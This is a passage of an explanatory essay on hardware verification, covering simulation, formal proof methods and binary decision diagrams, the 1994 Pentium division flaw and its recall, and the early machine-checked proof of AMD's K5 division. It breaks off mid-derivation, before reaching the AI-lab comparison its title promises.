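# What costly chip failures changed in hardware verification, and what that suggests about AI labs

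## How processors are checked before they are made

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Hardware verification checks whether a chip's design is correct before a factory makes it. This matters because chips are hard to repair. A software company can send out a corrected program within days, but most of what a processor does depends on the fixed arrangement of its transistors, and a fault there lasts for the life of the chip. In the best-known case, Intel began recalling Pentium processors in 1994 because they sometimes divided incorrectly, and the recall cost the company $475 million.

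Chip makers check their designs in two ways. Simulation testing runs a software model of the chip on chosen or random inputs and compares the results with a reference. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that, for every possible input, a design meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the design should do. Companies have long used both methods, but they have used simulation much more.

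### From code to silicon

A new processor starts as a plan of its main parts. Engineers then write its logic as code at the register-transfer level, or RTL. A line of RTL defines the value a storage element will hold after the next clock tick, based on what the chip holds now. For a counter, the line amounts to "zero if the reset signal is on, otherwise the present value plus one". Engineers use software to turn the RTL into a network of transistors, and the network into masks, which are the patterns that the factory prints onto silicon.

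Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that a new Intel design occupies more than 500 engineers for two to three years. About half of the work before manufacture goes into function and half into timing and physical layout. The code keeps changing for most of that time. In *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015), Seger charted an Intel project of 3.5 million lines in which engineers changed 250,000 lines in one week, so any check that has passed may need repeating within days.

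Testers start work at the same time as designers. They mostly test one large block of the chip at a time, because a block runs faster in simulation than the whole chip and is easier to steer into a particular situation. They then simulate the full chip to check whether the blocks work together. The testers begin with easy inputs, go on to hard ones, and then use coverage-driven testing, which Kaivola and colleagues call the main workhorse. In this method, they list every interesting situation they can think of and feed the model random inputs, weighted to hit those situations. They implicitly hope that the random inputs will also hit most of the situations that nobody listed.

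Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. The first chips can usually start an operating system and run some programs, but they need another nine to twelve months of work before they can be sold. A real chip runs far faster than any model of it, so testing it exposes faults that simulation missed. Finding the cause of a fault is harder than in simulation, though, because engineers can no longer see or control what happens inside the chip. If the repair needs new masks, the company pays for another round of manufacturing, called a respin.

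Some faults get past all these checks and reach customers. The maker then publishes an erratum, a notice that the chip departs from its documented behaviour. *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods* (Harrison, 2003) lists the usual remedies: a fix in a later version, a workaround, or a change to the documentation. A workaround may be new microcode, the low-level programs inside a processor, which the maker can partly update after sale. Most errata end with one of these remedies, and few people outside the industry hear of them.

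A fault costs far more the later it is found. O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides from Intel, put the cost at about a thousand dollars while engineers are still writing RTL, a million later in development and a billion once the product is on the market. These figures are round powers of ten rather than measurements, but the upward trend is not in dispute. Clarke and Kurshan (1996), in *Computer-aided verification*, estimated that catching an error before synthesis, the step that turns code into a circuit, can cut the cost of correcting it tenfold. At the RTL stage, a repair means editing some lines and running the tests again. After tape-out, it can mean new masks and a wait for the factory, and after sale, the cost rises in proportion to the number of chips in customers' hands.

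### Why testing cannot cover everything

An instruction that takes two 80-bit floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation) has 160 bits of input, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A 2.66 GHz processor that tried a new pair on every tick of its clock would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all.

Before tape-out, engineers can run only a model of the processor. Kaivola and colleagues report that full-chip simulation of Intel's Core i7 ran at 2 to 3 cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. At that rate, one computer would need about 28 to 42 years to simulate one second of the chip's operation. Even with a large server farm, Intel simulated no more cycles before tape-out than one real processor runs in a few minutes.

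Instructions with wider inputs have even more possible input patterns. Seger counts about 10¹⁵⁴ for one instruction with two 256-bit inputs. A circuit's response also depends on what it has stored, and Clarke and Kurshan point out that a system with only 250 bits of storage has at least 2²⁵⁰ states.

Testing a good selection of cases, rather than every case, works up to a point. Even Kaivola and colleagues, who set out to replace testing with proof, grant that coverage-driven testing yields "remarkably clean designs". But selected tests can miss rare combinations. Seger compares different ways of producing tests. Tests that an engineer writes by hand are easy to understand, but one would need an almost endless number of them. Purely random tests can create situations "no one would ever think of", but they need an almost endless number of cycles. Weighted random tests fall between the two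 and require close knowledge of the design.

Harrison also warns, with an example from number theory, that a claim can pass billions of tests and still be false. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number *n*. The difference between the true count and the estimate keeps the same sign for every *n* up to ten billion, but it changes sign at some larger *n*.

### Proving a circuit right

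Formal verification replaces testing a sample of cases with a proof that covers every case. Harrison distinguishes four layers: the actual requirements, the formal specification, the model of the design, and the actual system. A proof connects only the middle two, so a proved design can still fail if the specification does not capture what people wanted or if the silicon differs from the model.

Four techniques do most of the work, and small circuits are enough to show how each operates.

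**Symbolic simulation** runs a circuit model on variables instead of fixed values. O'Leary uses the example of a one-bit adder with inputs *p* and *q*. Its carry output should be 1 when both inputs are 1, and its sum output should be 1 when exactly one of them is. Ordinary simulation needs four runs to check this, for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A symbolic simulator keeps *p* and *q* as variables and computes an expression for each wire in the circuit. The carry is "*p* and *q*", and the sum is "*p* and not *q*, or *q* and not *p*". If both expressions match the specification, one run has verified all four cases. For an adder with two 64-bit inputs, one run would verify 2¹²⁸ cases.

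A refinement called symbolic trajectory evaluation adds a value X, meaning "unknown". An AND gate with 0 on one input and X on the other gives 0, whatever X stands for. Engineers keep the expressions short by putting X on every wire that is irrelevant to the question. Intel later based much of its arithmetic checking on this method.

**Equivalence checking** compares two descriptions of the same circuit. For example, the RTL might define the sum output as "*p* or *q* but not both", and a circuit designer might build it from four NAND gates, each of which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The first gate combines *p* with *q*. The second combines *p* with the first gate's output, the third combines *q* with that same output, and the fourth combines the results of the second and third. The final output simplifies to "*p* and not *q*, or *q* and not *p*", which matches the RTL for all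 inputs. Seger writes that by 2015 Intel ran every part of a design through this kind of check before tape-out, and that any design engineer could operate the tool. The check can't detect errors in the RTL itself, because a circuit that faithfully copies faulty RTL still passes.

In **model checking**, a program explores all states of a design to see whether a property holds. This method suits circuits whose behaviour unfolds over time. For example, an arbiter might control access to a data bus shared by two units, A and B. It stores two bits, "A has the bus" and "B has the bus", so it has four states. The specified properties are that A and B never have the bus at the same time, and that a unit that keeps requesting it eventually gets it. In a first design, a unit that requests the bus gets it unless the other unit already has it.

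The model checker starts from the state in which neither unit has the bus and tries all combinations of requests. When both units ask on the same tick, both receive the bus, and the first property fails. The program prints this sequence of steps, called a counterexample, for the designer to study. If the designer then changes the rule so that B receives the bus only when A is not asking, the search finds that the circuit can reach three states but not the forbidden fourth. Because the search has covered every reachable state, this result holds for runs of any length. The second property still fails, because A can ask on every tick and leave B waiting for ever.

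Edmund Clarke, one of the developers of model checking, writes in *25 Years of Model Checking* (Grumberg and Veith, 2008) that it is "impossible to overestimate the importance of the counterexample feature". An article by Clarke and Kurshan describes a case at the electronics company Fujitsu that supports this. A communications chip of about 111,000 gates duplicated some data and lost other data a few seconds after power-up. Reproducing the fault would have required simulating hundreds of millions of cycles. Ben Chen, an engineer, checked the main components with a model checker, found nothing wrong, and concluded that the fault lay in how they were connected. He then wrote a compact model of the chip that left out whatever had no bearing on the fault. In less than half an hour, the model checker found a counterexample, a sequence of just over 50 clock cycles that put the same address into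 a queue twice.

Chen had to shrink the model because each added storage bit doubles the number of states. Researchers call this state explosion, and Clarke concedes that it affects all model checkers.

**Theorem proving** gives up full automation. A person guides a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and in return the proof can cover infinitely many circuits together. Take the claim that an adder of any width puts out the sum of its two inputs, which O'Leary gives as an example of a theorem at Intel. One proof goes by induction. Suppose the lowest *k* columns work, so that for inputs *A* and *B* they give result bits *R* and a carry *c* with

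*c*·2ᵏ + *R* = *A* + *B*.

The next column receives one more bit of each number, *x* and *y*, together with the carry *c*. It puts out a sum bit *s* and a new carry *d* with 2*d* + *s* = *x* + *y* + *c*, which one can confirm by going through eight cases. It follows that

*d*·2ᵏ⁺¹ + *s*·2ᵏ + *R* = (*x* + *y* + *c*)·2ᵏ + *R* = (*x*·2ᵏ + *A*) + (*y*·2ᵏ + *B*),

and the adder with *k* + 1 columns works too. With no columns there is nothing to add and the carry is 0, so the claim holds for every width.

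In Harrison's ordering of the methods, the more general ones are less automated, and interactive theorem proving is the most general and least automated. Clarke and Kurshan object that theorem provers can confirm a correct design but cannot easily locate the flaw in an incorrect one. Because a design contains errors for most of its development, they argue, theorem provers are useful only late in a project, and they usually need an expert to run them.

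### Decision diagrams, and the trouble with multiplication

Symbolic simulation, equivalence checking and model checking all need a way to store logic functions and compare them. Written-out expressions are poorly suited to this because the same function can be written in many ways. The ordered version of the binary decision diagram, which the computer scientist Randal Bryant published in 1986, made these techniques practical. His later survey, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992), describes it as a graph that gives each function a single standard form.

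His first example is a function of three variables that is 1 when *x₃* is 1 and at least one of *x₁* and *x₂* is also 1. It can be drawn as a tree of questions, with one about *x₁* at the top, two about *x₂* below it, four about *x₃* below those, and eight answers at the bottom. All the 0s at the bottom merge into one, and so do all the 1s. Three of the four questions about *x₃* then lead to the same answers, so they merge. Any question whose two branches lead to the same place has no effect and can be deleted. Three questions remain. If *x₁* is 1, the next question is about *x₃*. If *x₁* is 0, the next question is about *x₂*, and the one about *x₃* follows only if *x₂* is 1.

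For a fixed order of the variables, each function has only one simplified graph, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their graphs match. The computer builds the graphs directly from the gates and never has to list the input cases. The graphs also help with model checking, where one graph can represent an enormous set of states. The Bell Labs researcher Robert Kurshan recalls in his essay for Grumberg and Veith that model checkers could handle around 20 storage bits when they listed states one by one, and 100 to 200 with decision diagrams.

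The method is practical only if the graphs stay small, and their size depends first on the order of the variables. Bryant considers the function *a₁b₁* + *a₂b₂* + … + *aₙbₙ*, which is 1 when both members of at least one pair are 1. If the order keeps each pair together, the graph needs 2*n* questions. If all the *a*s come before all the *b*s, it needs 2(2ⁿ − 1), because every combination of *a* values needs its own branch. For 32 pairs, the first order needs 64 questions and the second needs about 8.6 billion.

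Addition behaves like this function. Each column of a sum depends only on its own two bits and a single carry from the column below, so an order that takes the numbers column by column gives a graph that grows only in proportion to their width. Multiplication has no such order. Long multiplication multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, and a bit in the middle of the product depends on a great many of these results and on the carries from all the columns below. Many of the bits that must be combined are therefore far apart in the order, and the graph needs separate branches for a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the width. Bryant had proved by 1991 that this happens with every order, so no better heuristic for choosing one can avoid it.

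Multiplication is still hard to verify, even with faster computers. In his essay for Grumberg and Veith, Bryant gave programs 900 seconds to prove that (*x* + *y*) + *z* always equals *x* + (*y* + *z*), and that the same holds for multiplication. For addition, decision diagrams and a satisfiability solver, which searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, both handled 32-bit numbers, the largest he tried. For multiplication, the diagrams reached only 8 bits and the solver 5, while trying every case reached 12.

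Chip makers had difficulty checking multipliers and dividers. These circuits have so many possible inputs that they are hard to test thoroughly, and the automatic proof methods also failed on them.

### What existed before 1994

Formal verification predates the Pentium recall by decades. The logician Moshe Vardi, in his essay for Grumberg and Veith, traces the field to 1957, when Alonzo Church proposed using logic to specify circuits with memory and asked how to decide whether a given circuit meets its specification. Programs that prove theorems date from around 1960. Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking in about 1980. The ideas behind equivalence checking date from roughly the same time, but commercial products needed decision diagrams, which came later.

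Industry was involved early, above all at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Gerard Holzmann's verifier found its first real bug there in November 1980, in telephone switching software. In 1983 Kurshan applied an early version of his model checker, COSPAN, to a communication protocol and found two errors in AT&T's implementation. From 1987 to 1989 he worked with a development group on a controller chip of about 200,000 transistors, medium-sized for its day. AT&T had at first rejected the project because it expected development to take 30 staff years. The group used model checking from the start of the design process, checked more than 200 properties, and finished in six staff years. The chip ran at half the expected speed, partly because the designers had simplified it to make it easier to verify, but it passed its system tests easily.

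Despite this success, the same group declined to use the method on its next chip because it could not rely on research software that nobody was obliged to maintain. AT&T's tool department would not take over maintenance until twenty development teams asked for it.

Intel first encountered COSPAN in 1990, when Kurshan gave a short course at the company's site in Israel. Engineers there challenged him to verify the cache protocol of the P5, which Intel later sold as the Pentium. A cache protocol keeps copies of the same data consistent across a computer's fast memories. Intel had simulated this one for 13 months, with billions of test inputs and no known problems left. Kurshan modelled it from diagrams on a board, and for ten days the engineers attributed each error he found to a mistake in his model. The error he found in version 19 of the model turned out to be a real bug in the P5. COSPAN,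 a formal tool, had thus caught a fault in the Pentium four years before the recall, in a different part of the chip from the divider. Intel then offered $250,000 for the software, AT&T asked for $2.5 million, and the talks collapsed after a year. This is Kurshan's account of his own product, so it may be biased, although it doesn't flatter either company.

Intel was already funding research on how to verify multipliers when the faulty divider went on sale. Limor Fix, who worked on Intel's verification tools, writes in her essay for Grumberg and Veith that the company began building model-checking systems in 1990. According to O'Leary's chronology, Intel and an industry research consortium funded academic work by Clarke, Bryant and Carl Seger between 1990 and 1994. Some of the money went to symbolic trajectory evaluation, and some went to diagrams that represent whole numbers instead of single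 bits, which were meant for arithmetic that ordinary decision diagrams can't handle.

Kurshan recalls that IBM recognised at about the same time as Intel that designs were outgrowing simulation. By 1993, AT&T's chip division had begun to support COSPAN in earnest, and it released the tool to its own engineers under the name FormalCheck. Kurshan writes that very few companies outside AT&T were then ready to consider formal verification seriously. By his account, Motorola and Texas Instruments were looking ahead but would not yet have been serious customers.

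Formal verification tools had already found real bugs in commercial designs, but hardly any product teams used them routinely. That began to change at Intel in 1995, when, according to Fix, its engineers started using formal tools to check properties of their designs. O'Leary records that Intel set up a research group for formal verification early that year. Both steps came within months of the recall, which may well have hastened them, but work on the underlying tools had begun about five years earlier.

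## The Pentium division error and the 1994 recall

A fault in the Pentium's divider, the circuit that divides floating-point numbers, led to the recall. Intel launched the chip in 1993 and wanted to sell it for scientific and engineering work, where rival processors were faster. Halfhill (1995) explains in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* that the previous chip, the 486, computed one bit of a quotient per clock tick, and that Intel's engineers chose a method that computes two. The method, SRT division, is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

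### How SRT division works

In school long division, one picks a digit, subtracts that many times the divisor, shifts the remainder one place and repeats. SRT division on the Pentium does the same in base 4, but its digits run from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 3. A circuit can easily produce the multiples of the divisor that these digits require, because doubling a binary number takes only a shift, while tripling it takes an addition.

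Write *p* for the current remainder and *d* for the divisor. Both start between 1 and 2. Each step picks a digit *q* and computes the next remainder,

*p*′ = 4(*p* − *q*·*d*),

and the quotient is *q₀* + *q₁*/4 + *q₂*/16 + … .

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, divides 1.875 by 1 as an example. The first digit is 2, which leaves 4(1.875 − 2) = −0.5. The next digit is −1, which leaves 4(−0.5 + 1) = 2, and a final digit of 2 leaves 0. The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. A second digit of 0 also works. It leaves 4(−0.5) = −2, so the third digit is −2, and the quotient is again 2 + 0 − 2/16 = 1.875. Because more than one digit can work, the circuit needs only approximate values of *p* and *d* to choose one.

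A digit *q* works if *p*/*d* is within 2/3 of it. The subtraction then brings *p*/*d* between −2/3 and 2/3, and multiplying by 4 brings it between −8/3 and 8/3. The five digits cover exactly that range, so the next step can also find a digit. The ranges for neighbouring digits overlap by 1/3, so both 1 and 2 work, for example, when *p*/*d* is between 4/3 and 5/3.

The bound |*p*/*d*| ≤ 8/3 is therefore an invariant, a condition that every correct step preserves. It can't be relaxed, because the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. If *p*/*d* exceeds 8/3, no choice of later digits gives the right quotient.

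The Pentium looks up each digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 cells. Four bits of the divisor select one of 16 columns, and seven bits of the remainder select one of 128 rows. By Halfhill's count, 1,066 of the cells should hold a digit. The rest lie outside the bound, so a correct division never reads them, and Intel filled them with 0.

In five columns, a cell just inside the upper bound also held 0, where it needed 2. Suppose *p*/*d* is almost 8/3. The digit 2 gives a new value of almost 4(8/3 − 2) = 8/3, which is still allowed, but the digit 0 gives almost 4 × 8/3 = 32/3, four times the limit. SRT division can't correct such a mistake later, although Edelman writes that many people believed it could. It can only make up for a choice between two valid digits. The chip gives no warning and computes all the following digits from a wrong remainder.

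### One division, digit by digit

Tim Coe, an engineer at Vitesse Semiconductor, found what became the standard example. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives the two results:

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.333820449… (correct)

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.333739068… (flawed Pentium)

The chip first scales the two numbers to 1.000365 and 1.4999995, so that both lie between 1 and 2. It then runs the recurrence shown below and doubles the quotient at the end.

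| Step | *p*/*d* | Digit from the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6669 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.3324 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.3294 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.3177 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.2710 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.0839 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.3357 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.6571 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.6285 | 0 (should be 2) |

At step 7 both −1 and 0 are valid digits. The chip selects −1, which brings *p*/*d* close to the upper bound of 2.6667. Two steps later the chip reads one of the bad cells, which gives the digit 0 instead of 2, so *p*/*d* becomes 10.51 instead of 2.51.

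Pratt (1995) shows in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that the next step depends on the register that holds the remainder. The register covers only the range from −8 to 8, so larger values wrap round, as a car's mileage counter does. The remainder *p* should now be 15.77, but the chip reads it as 15.77 − 16 = −0.23. The lost 16 corresponds to exactly 256 in the original numbers, so the Pentium has in effect divided 4,195,579, instead of 4,195,835, by 3,145,727. Multiplying its answer by 3,145,727 therefore gives 4,195,579.

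This example is close to the worst case. Most of the errors appear around the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

### Why testing missed the fault

Five of the 2,048 cells are bad, but only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong, because the chip can reach those cells only through a very specific sequence of steps.

Reaching the bad cells depends on a shortcut in the divider. Adding long binary numbers is slow because a carry may have to travel through every column. The Pentium therefore keeps the remainder as two numbers, one for the sums and one for the carries, and doesn't combine them until the end. To find a row of the table, it adds only their leading bits, so the row is sometimes one lower than the true remainder would give. This is harmless with a correct table, but it can change which of two valid digits the chip picks. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, simulated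 the divider without this shortcut, and it never reached the bad cells.

Even with the shortcut, the error occurs only under strict conditions. Edelman proves that the chip can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, which requires a divisor with six 1s in a row in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. He also shows that the first eight digits of the quotient are always correct. Coe's divisor is 1.0 followed by twenty 1s in binary, and its division fails at the ninth digit, the earliest possible.

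Pratt estimates that a finished Pentium dividing random numbers continuously would make an error about every 75 minutes. A test on real chips could therefore have found the flaw, provided that something checked each answer against a correct one. Simulation before tape-out was too slow to find it this way. Even at a thousandth of the chip's speed, a simulation would take about 52 days to reach an error.

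Carefully chosen tests could also miss the error, because, as Pratt points out, engineers who try to exercise every cell of a table will write no test for a cell they believe to be unreachable. Shirriff describes a circuit in the Pentium that tested this table by stepping through the addresses and computing a checksum of the contents. The circuit could not catch the error because it only confirmed that the table held the values Intel intended, and some of those values were wrong.

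### How the cells came to be empty

Intel explained the flaw in a 31-page white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994). According to the paper, engineers computed the table correctly, then wrote a script to load it into the chip's logic array, the block of circuitry that stores the table in compressed form. An error in the script left out a few entries. Halfhill puts the number at five and adds that nobody checked the array against the original table.

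Thirty years later, Shirriff examined the array of a faulty Pentium under a microscope and worked out the table's contents from the positions of the transistors. He found 16 missing entries. The chip can reach five of them, and the other eleven have no effect.

Because the row can come out one too low, the designers had to move some of the boundaries between digits down by one row, or 1/8. The top boundary of the region for digit 2 should have stayed where it was, since correct remainders still reach that high. Lowering it too excludes exactly the 16 missing cells. Shirriff concludes that Intel used the wrong line when it generated the table, then copied the table correctly. Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995 without seeing the silicon.

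Shirriff's account fits the evidence better, because a copying slip is unlikely to have left out exactly the cells between two mathematical lines. He allows that Intel's statement may be true in a narrow sense, if the "script" was the program that calculated the table. He rejects a third account, from Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro. Colwell says managers pressed the engineers to shrink a table inherited from the 486, and the engineers relied on a faulty proof that the smaller table was safe. But the 486 used a different division method and had no such table, and the Pentium's array had spare rows.

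Equivalence checking could have caught the error if a script dropped entries from a correct table, but catching a table that was wrong from the start requires checking it against the arithmetic of division. Later proofs of SRT dividers did this by showing that the remainder always stays within its bound.

Intel fixed the error by filling all the unused cells at the top and bottom of the table with 2, so that no division could retrieve an unexpected 0 from there. The new table needed only 74 rows of logic instead of 112 because it had fewer jagged edges.

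### From a quiet fix to a full replacement offer

Intel found the error itself. One history of the company, cited by Shirriff, dates the discovery to May 1994, while other accounts give June or later in the summer. Shirriff suspects that more than one person found it. Nicely later heard that Intel had found it while testing a similar divider for the Pentium Pro.

Andy Grove, Intel's president, described what followed in an open letter, *My Perspective on Pentium* (Grove, 1994). A group of mathematicians and scientists studied the error for months and concluded that users were more likely to see their computers break down than to encounter the error. Intel corrected it in the next revision of the chip but did not mention it, even in the errata lists it gave to computer makers.

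Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was meanwhile using several computers to count prime numbers and add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. He added a Pentium in March 1994. On 13 June he noticed that one of his counts disagreed with the published value, and he spent the summer looking for mistakes in his program. He found a bug in his compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, and mistook it for the cause. On 4 October he found a new discrepancy between the Pentium and a 486, and he traced it to a single operation, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. Over the next weeks he ruled out the compiler, the motherboard and the data bus. On 22 October he reproduced the error on a display computer in an office-supply shop.

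Nicely called Intel's technical support on 24 October. After six days without a useful answer, he emailed about a dozen programmers and computer journalists, asking them to test other Pentiums. A copy reached a CompuServe forum on 1 November. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* recounts that the Norwegian programmer Terje Mathisen confirmed the error within hours of hearing of it and started an internet newsgroup discussion on 3 November. Coe worked out the hidden division method in that discussion from the pattern of wrong answers.

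The trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* published the story on 7 November. An Intel spokesman replied, "This doesn't even qualify as an errata," according to *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide* in Dr. Dobb's. Nicely then signed a nondisclosure agreement with Intel about possible consulting work and refused to discuss the bug for almost two weeks. He said afterwards that he had misread the agreement. CNN reported the story on 21 or 22 November, and other national media followed.

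Grove's letter of 27 November offered new chips only to people who did heavy scientific or floating-point calculations, and they first had to talk to an Intel technician. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade analysis from that December, reports that callers who said they did such work received a chip in return for a $400 deposit. Intel's staff tried to talk other callers out of a replacement, but would eventually send one to anyone who insisted. Critics online compared Intel to a carmaker that responds to a brake defect by interviewing each driver about speed and braking habits.

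On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers and published its own estimate of the error rate, which was far higher than Intel's. Eight days later, Intel (1994) offered a free replacement chip to any owner who asked, at any time during the life of the computer. Grove apologised for a policy that had "seemed arrogant and uncaring" to some people, but said in the same statement that most people still didn't need a replacement.

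### Once in 27,000 years, or every 24 days

Intel and IBM both estimated how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong result. IBM Research (1994) set out its assumptions next to Intel's.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that people divide | Every bit pattern equally likely | Results of everyday decimal arithmetic |
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
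| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

For its error rate, IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 is dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 then triggers the error. For its daily count of divisions, it assumed about 4,700 a second for 15 minutes. The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of 90 for the error rate and 4,200 for the number of divisions, so most of the gap comes from their assumptions about how many divisions users perform.

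IBM had the better argument on the error rate, because the numbers in a spreadsheet are not random. The most dangerous divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, and ordinary arithmetic produces such values. For example, computers store 4.1 and 1.1 approximately, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly less than 3. Pratt calls such numbers "bruised integers". He took pairs of whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided one by the other. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999, a flawed Pentium gives 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. Shirriff considers such cases contrived, because anyone who starts from damaged numbers has already lost some accuracy.

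IBM's figure for the number of divisions doesn't hold up, because a recalculated spreadsheet mostly repeats the divisions it did before, and dividing the same two numbers on the flawed chip always gives the same result. Gwennap points out that IBM's typical user would need a spreadsheet with 4.2 million different numbers over a day. Intel examined 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said they confirmed its estimate, but Intel chose the sample itself.

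Experience with the chip also supports Intel's estimate. Nicely notes that about a million people used Pentiums for over a year before anyone outside the company noticed the fault. He later left flawed chips in two public computers at his workplace and offered a reward to anyone who encountered the error without deliberately provoking it, but nobody claimed the reward in five years. He thought Intel's estimate was a bit optimistic but much closer to the truth than IBM's.

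Engineers and scientists had more reason to worry. Gwennap estimated that an engineering program doing 100 million divisions a day would produce a wrong result about every three months, and that the error would usually, but not always, be too small to matter.

### What it cost, and why so much

On 17 January, Intel (1995) announced a pre-tax charge of $475 million. According to Tech Monitor, it covered expected replacements and the reduced value of flawed chips still in stock. Intel's *Consolidated Statements of Income* show 1994 revenue of $11.52 billion, so the charge was about 4% of revenue. It reduced profit before tax by almost 12%, from $4.08 billion to $3.60 billion, and equalled 43% of Intel's research and development spending that year.

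Intel could afford the recall. Its revenue rose 31% in 1994, and its net income fell only slightly, from $2.30 billion to $2.29 billion. Dr. Dobb's reported that sales of Pentium computers fell more than 20% in December, but Intel said shipments of the chip had doubled from the third quarter to the fourth.

Hardly anyone had received a wrong answer in normal use, so the cost of the recall can't reflect the harm the error did. Much of the cost arose because Intel had no way to repair the chip in place. The Pentium's microcode was fixed at manufacture, and Intel didn't make part of it changeable until the Pentium Pro in 1995. Programmers found a way to avoid the fault in software. Before dividing by a divisor that could trigger the fault, a program multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but breaks up the run of 1s in the divisor. This helped only people who obtained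 new versions of their programs, and everyone else needed a new chip.

The error was also easy to demonstrate, since anyone with a spreadsheet could type in Coe's numbers and see the wrong answer every time. Ken Shoemaker, who worked on the Pentium, thought this explained the outcry, because Intel was telling customers they would never encounter an error they could see on their own screens. People paid much less attention to an earlier fault and soon forgot it. Some of Intel's 386 chips multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, but only at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. Intel stamped them as suitable only for 16-bit software and kept selling them.

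The 386 also came out before Intel tried to become a household name. Intel's main customers then were computer makers, and its engineers settled problems directly with theirs. In 1991 Intel began the "Intel Inside" campaign, which advertised its chips to people buying computers. When the Pentium turned out to be faulty, those people blamed Intel. In its 1994 annual report, Intel called the episode a "strategic turning point" and said that the PC had become a consumer tool whose buyers expected more.

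Finally, Intel's response made matters worse. It had kept the fault quiet for months, and its support staff did not know to pass on a report like Nicely's. Shirriff thinks the affair might have ended in early November if Intel had not decided who deserved a new chip. Before the change of policy, Gwennap expected the restricted offer to cost less than $10 million and a complete recall more than $1 billion, at $250 for each of 4 to 5 million chips. The cheaper offer angered customers so much that Intel had to give it up within a month. According to The Moscow Times' *Intel Offers to Replace Chip*, Grove told reporters that Intel had changed its mind because of customers' "continued unhappiness" with a "highhanded policy".

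### What Intel said it changed

Tom Waldrop, a long-serving Intel employee, listed the company's lessons for TechRadar's *Pentium FDIV* (2014), drawing on books by Grove and by Albert Yu, another Intel executive. Several concern customers. Intel set up permanent telephone support and online discussion groups, and cut its response time on urgent matters from days to minutes. It also began to publish all the errata it found. This last change can be confirmed from Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium, which contained 21 errata, including the division error.

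Waldrop said Intel "dramatically improved" its validation methods and looked for ways to design products without errors from the beginning. He gave no details or figures, and he was speaking for the company twenty years after the event. Neither he nor Grove, in the December 1994 apology, mentioned mathematical proof.

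## The first machine-checked proofs of division at AMD and Intel, 1995 to 2005

In the spring of 1995, while the Pentium error was still in the news, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) was finishing the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class. The factory had not yet made any K5 chips, so AMD had time to re-examine the division algorithm and repair it if necessary. *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors* gives two reasons AMD could not rely on ordinary review. The algorithm was a trade secret, so outside specialists could not see it, and mathematicians come to trust a proof only after many of them have read it, which would have taken too long. In May AMD hired Computational Logic, Inc., a firm in Austin, Texas, that had been trying since 1987 to bring verification research into industry. The firm was to construct a proof and have a computer check every step.

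J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann of Computational Logic worked on the proof with Tom Lynch, the AMD engineer who had designed the division algorithm. Only Moore worked on it full-time. They began in June and finished by mid-August, nine weeks after Computational Logic first saw the microcode, and found no bugs.

Brock and colleagues say the Pentium error prompted the project, though they cite the headlines rather than Intel's costs. AMD also had its own reasons. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) write in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* that the K5's method broke the assumptions of the usual theory of SRT division, so nobody could assume it rounded correctly. According to Lynch's biography in the same article, he worked on the microcode in 1994 and devised a checking strategy that added hand and machine proofs to conventional tests. The recall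 therefore probably explains the project's timing and AMD's willingness to pay outsiders better than it explains the company's interest in proof.

### The K5 theorem

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires a processor to return the result it would get by computing the exact answer and then rounding it once. Moore and his colleagues proved that the K5's division program does this. Let *p* and *d* be floating-point numbers with up to 64 significant bits, with *d* not zero, and let *mode* be one of six rounding rules together with a target length of at most 64 bits. Then

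divide(*p*, *d*, *mode*) = round(*p*/*d*, *mode*).

The left side is the output of a 32-line program, and the right side is the exact quotient, rounded once. They also proved that every intermediate result fits in the register the program assigns to it, which particularly interested AMD's designers.

The program works in three stages. It approximates 1/*d*, uses the approximation to find four large quotient digits, and adds the digits together.

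### Newton-Raphson division

The first stage uses Newton-Raphson iteration, which turns a rough reciprocal *x* into a better one by computing

*x*′ = *x*(2 − *d*·*x*).

If *x* has relative error *e*, then *x* = (1 − *e*)/*d* and *d*·*x* = 1 − *e*. The formula gives

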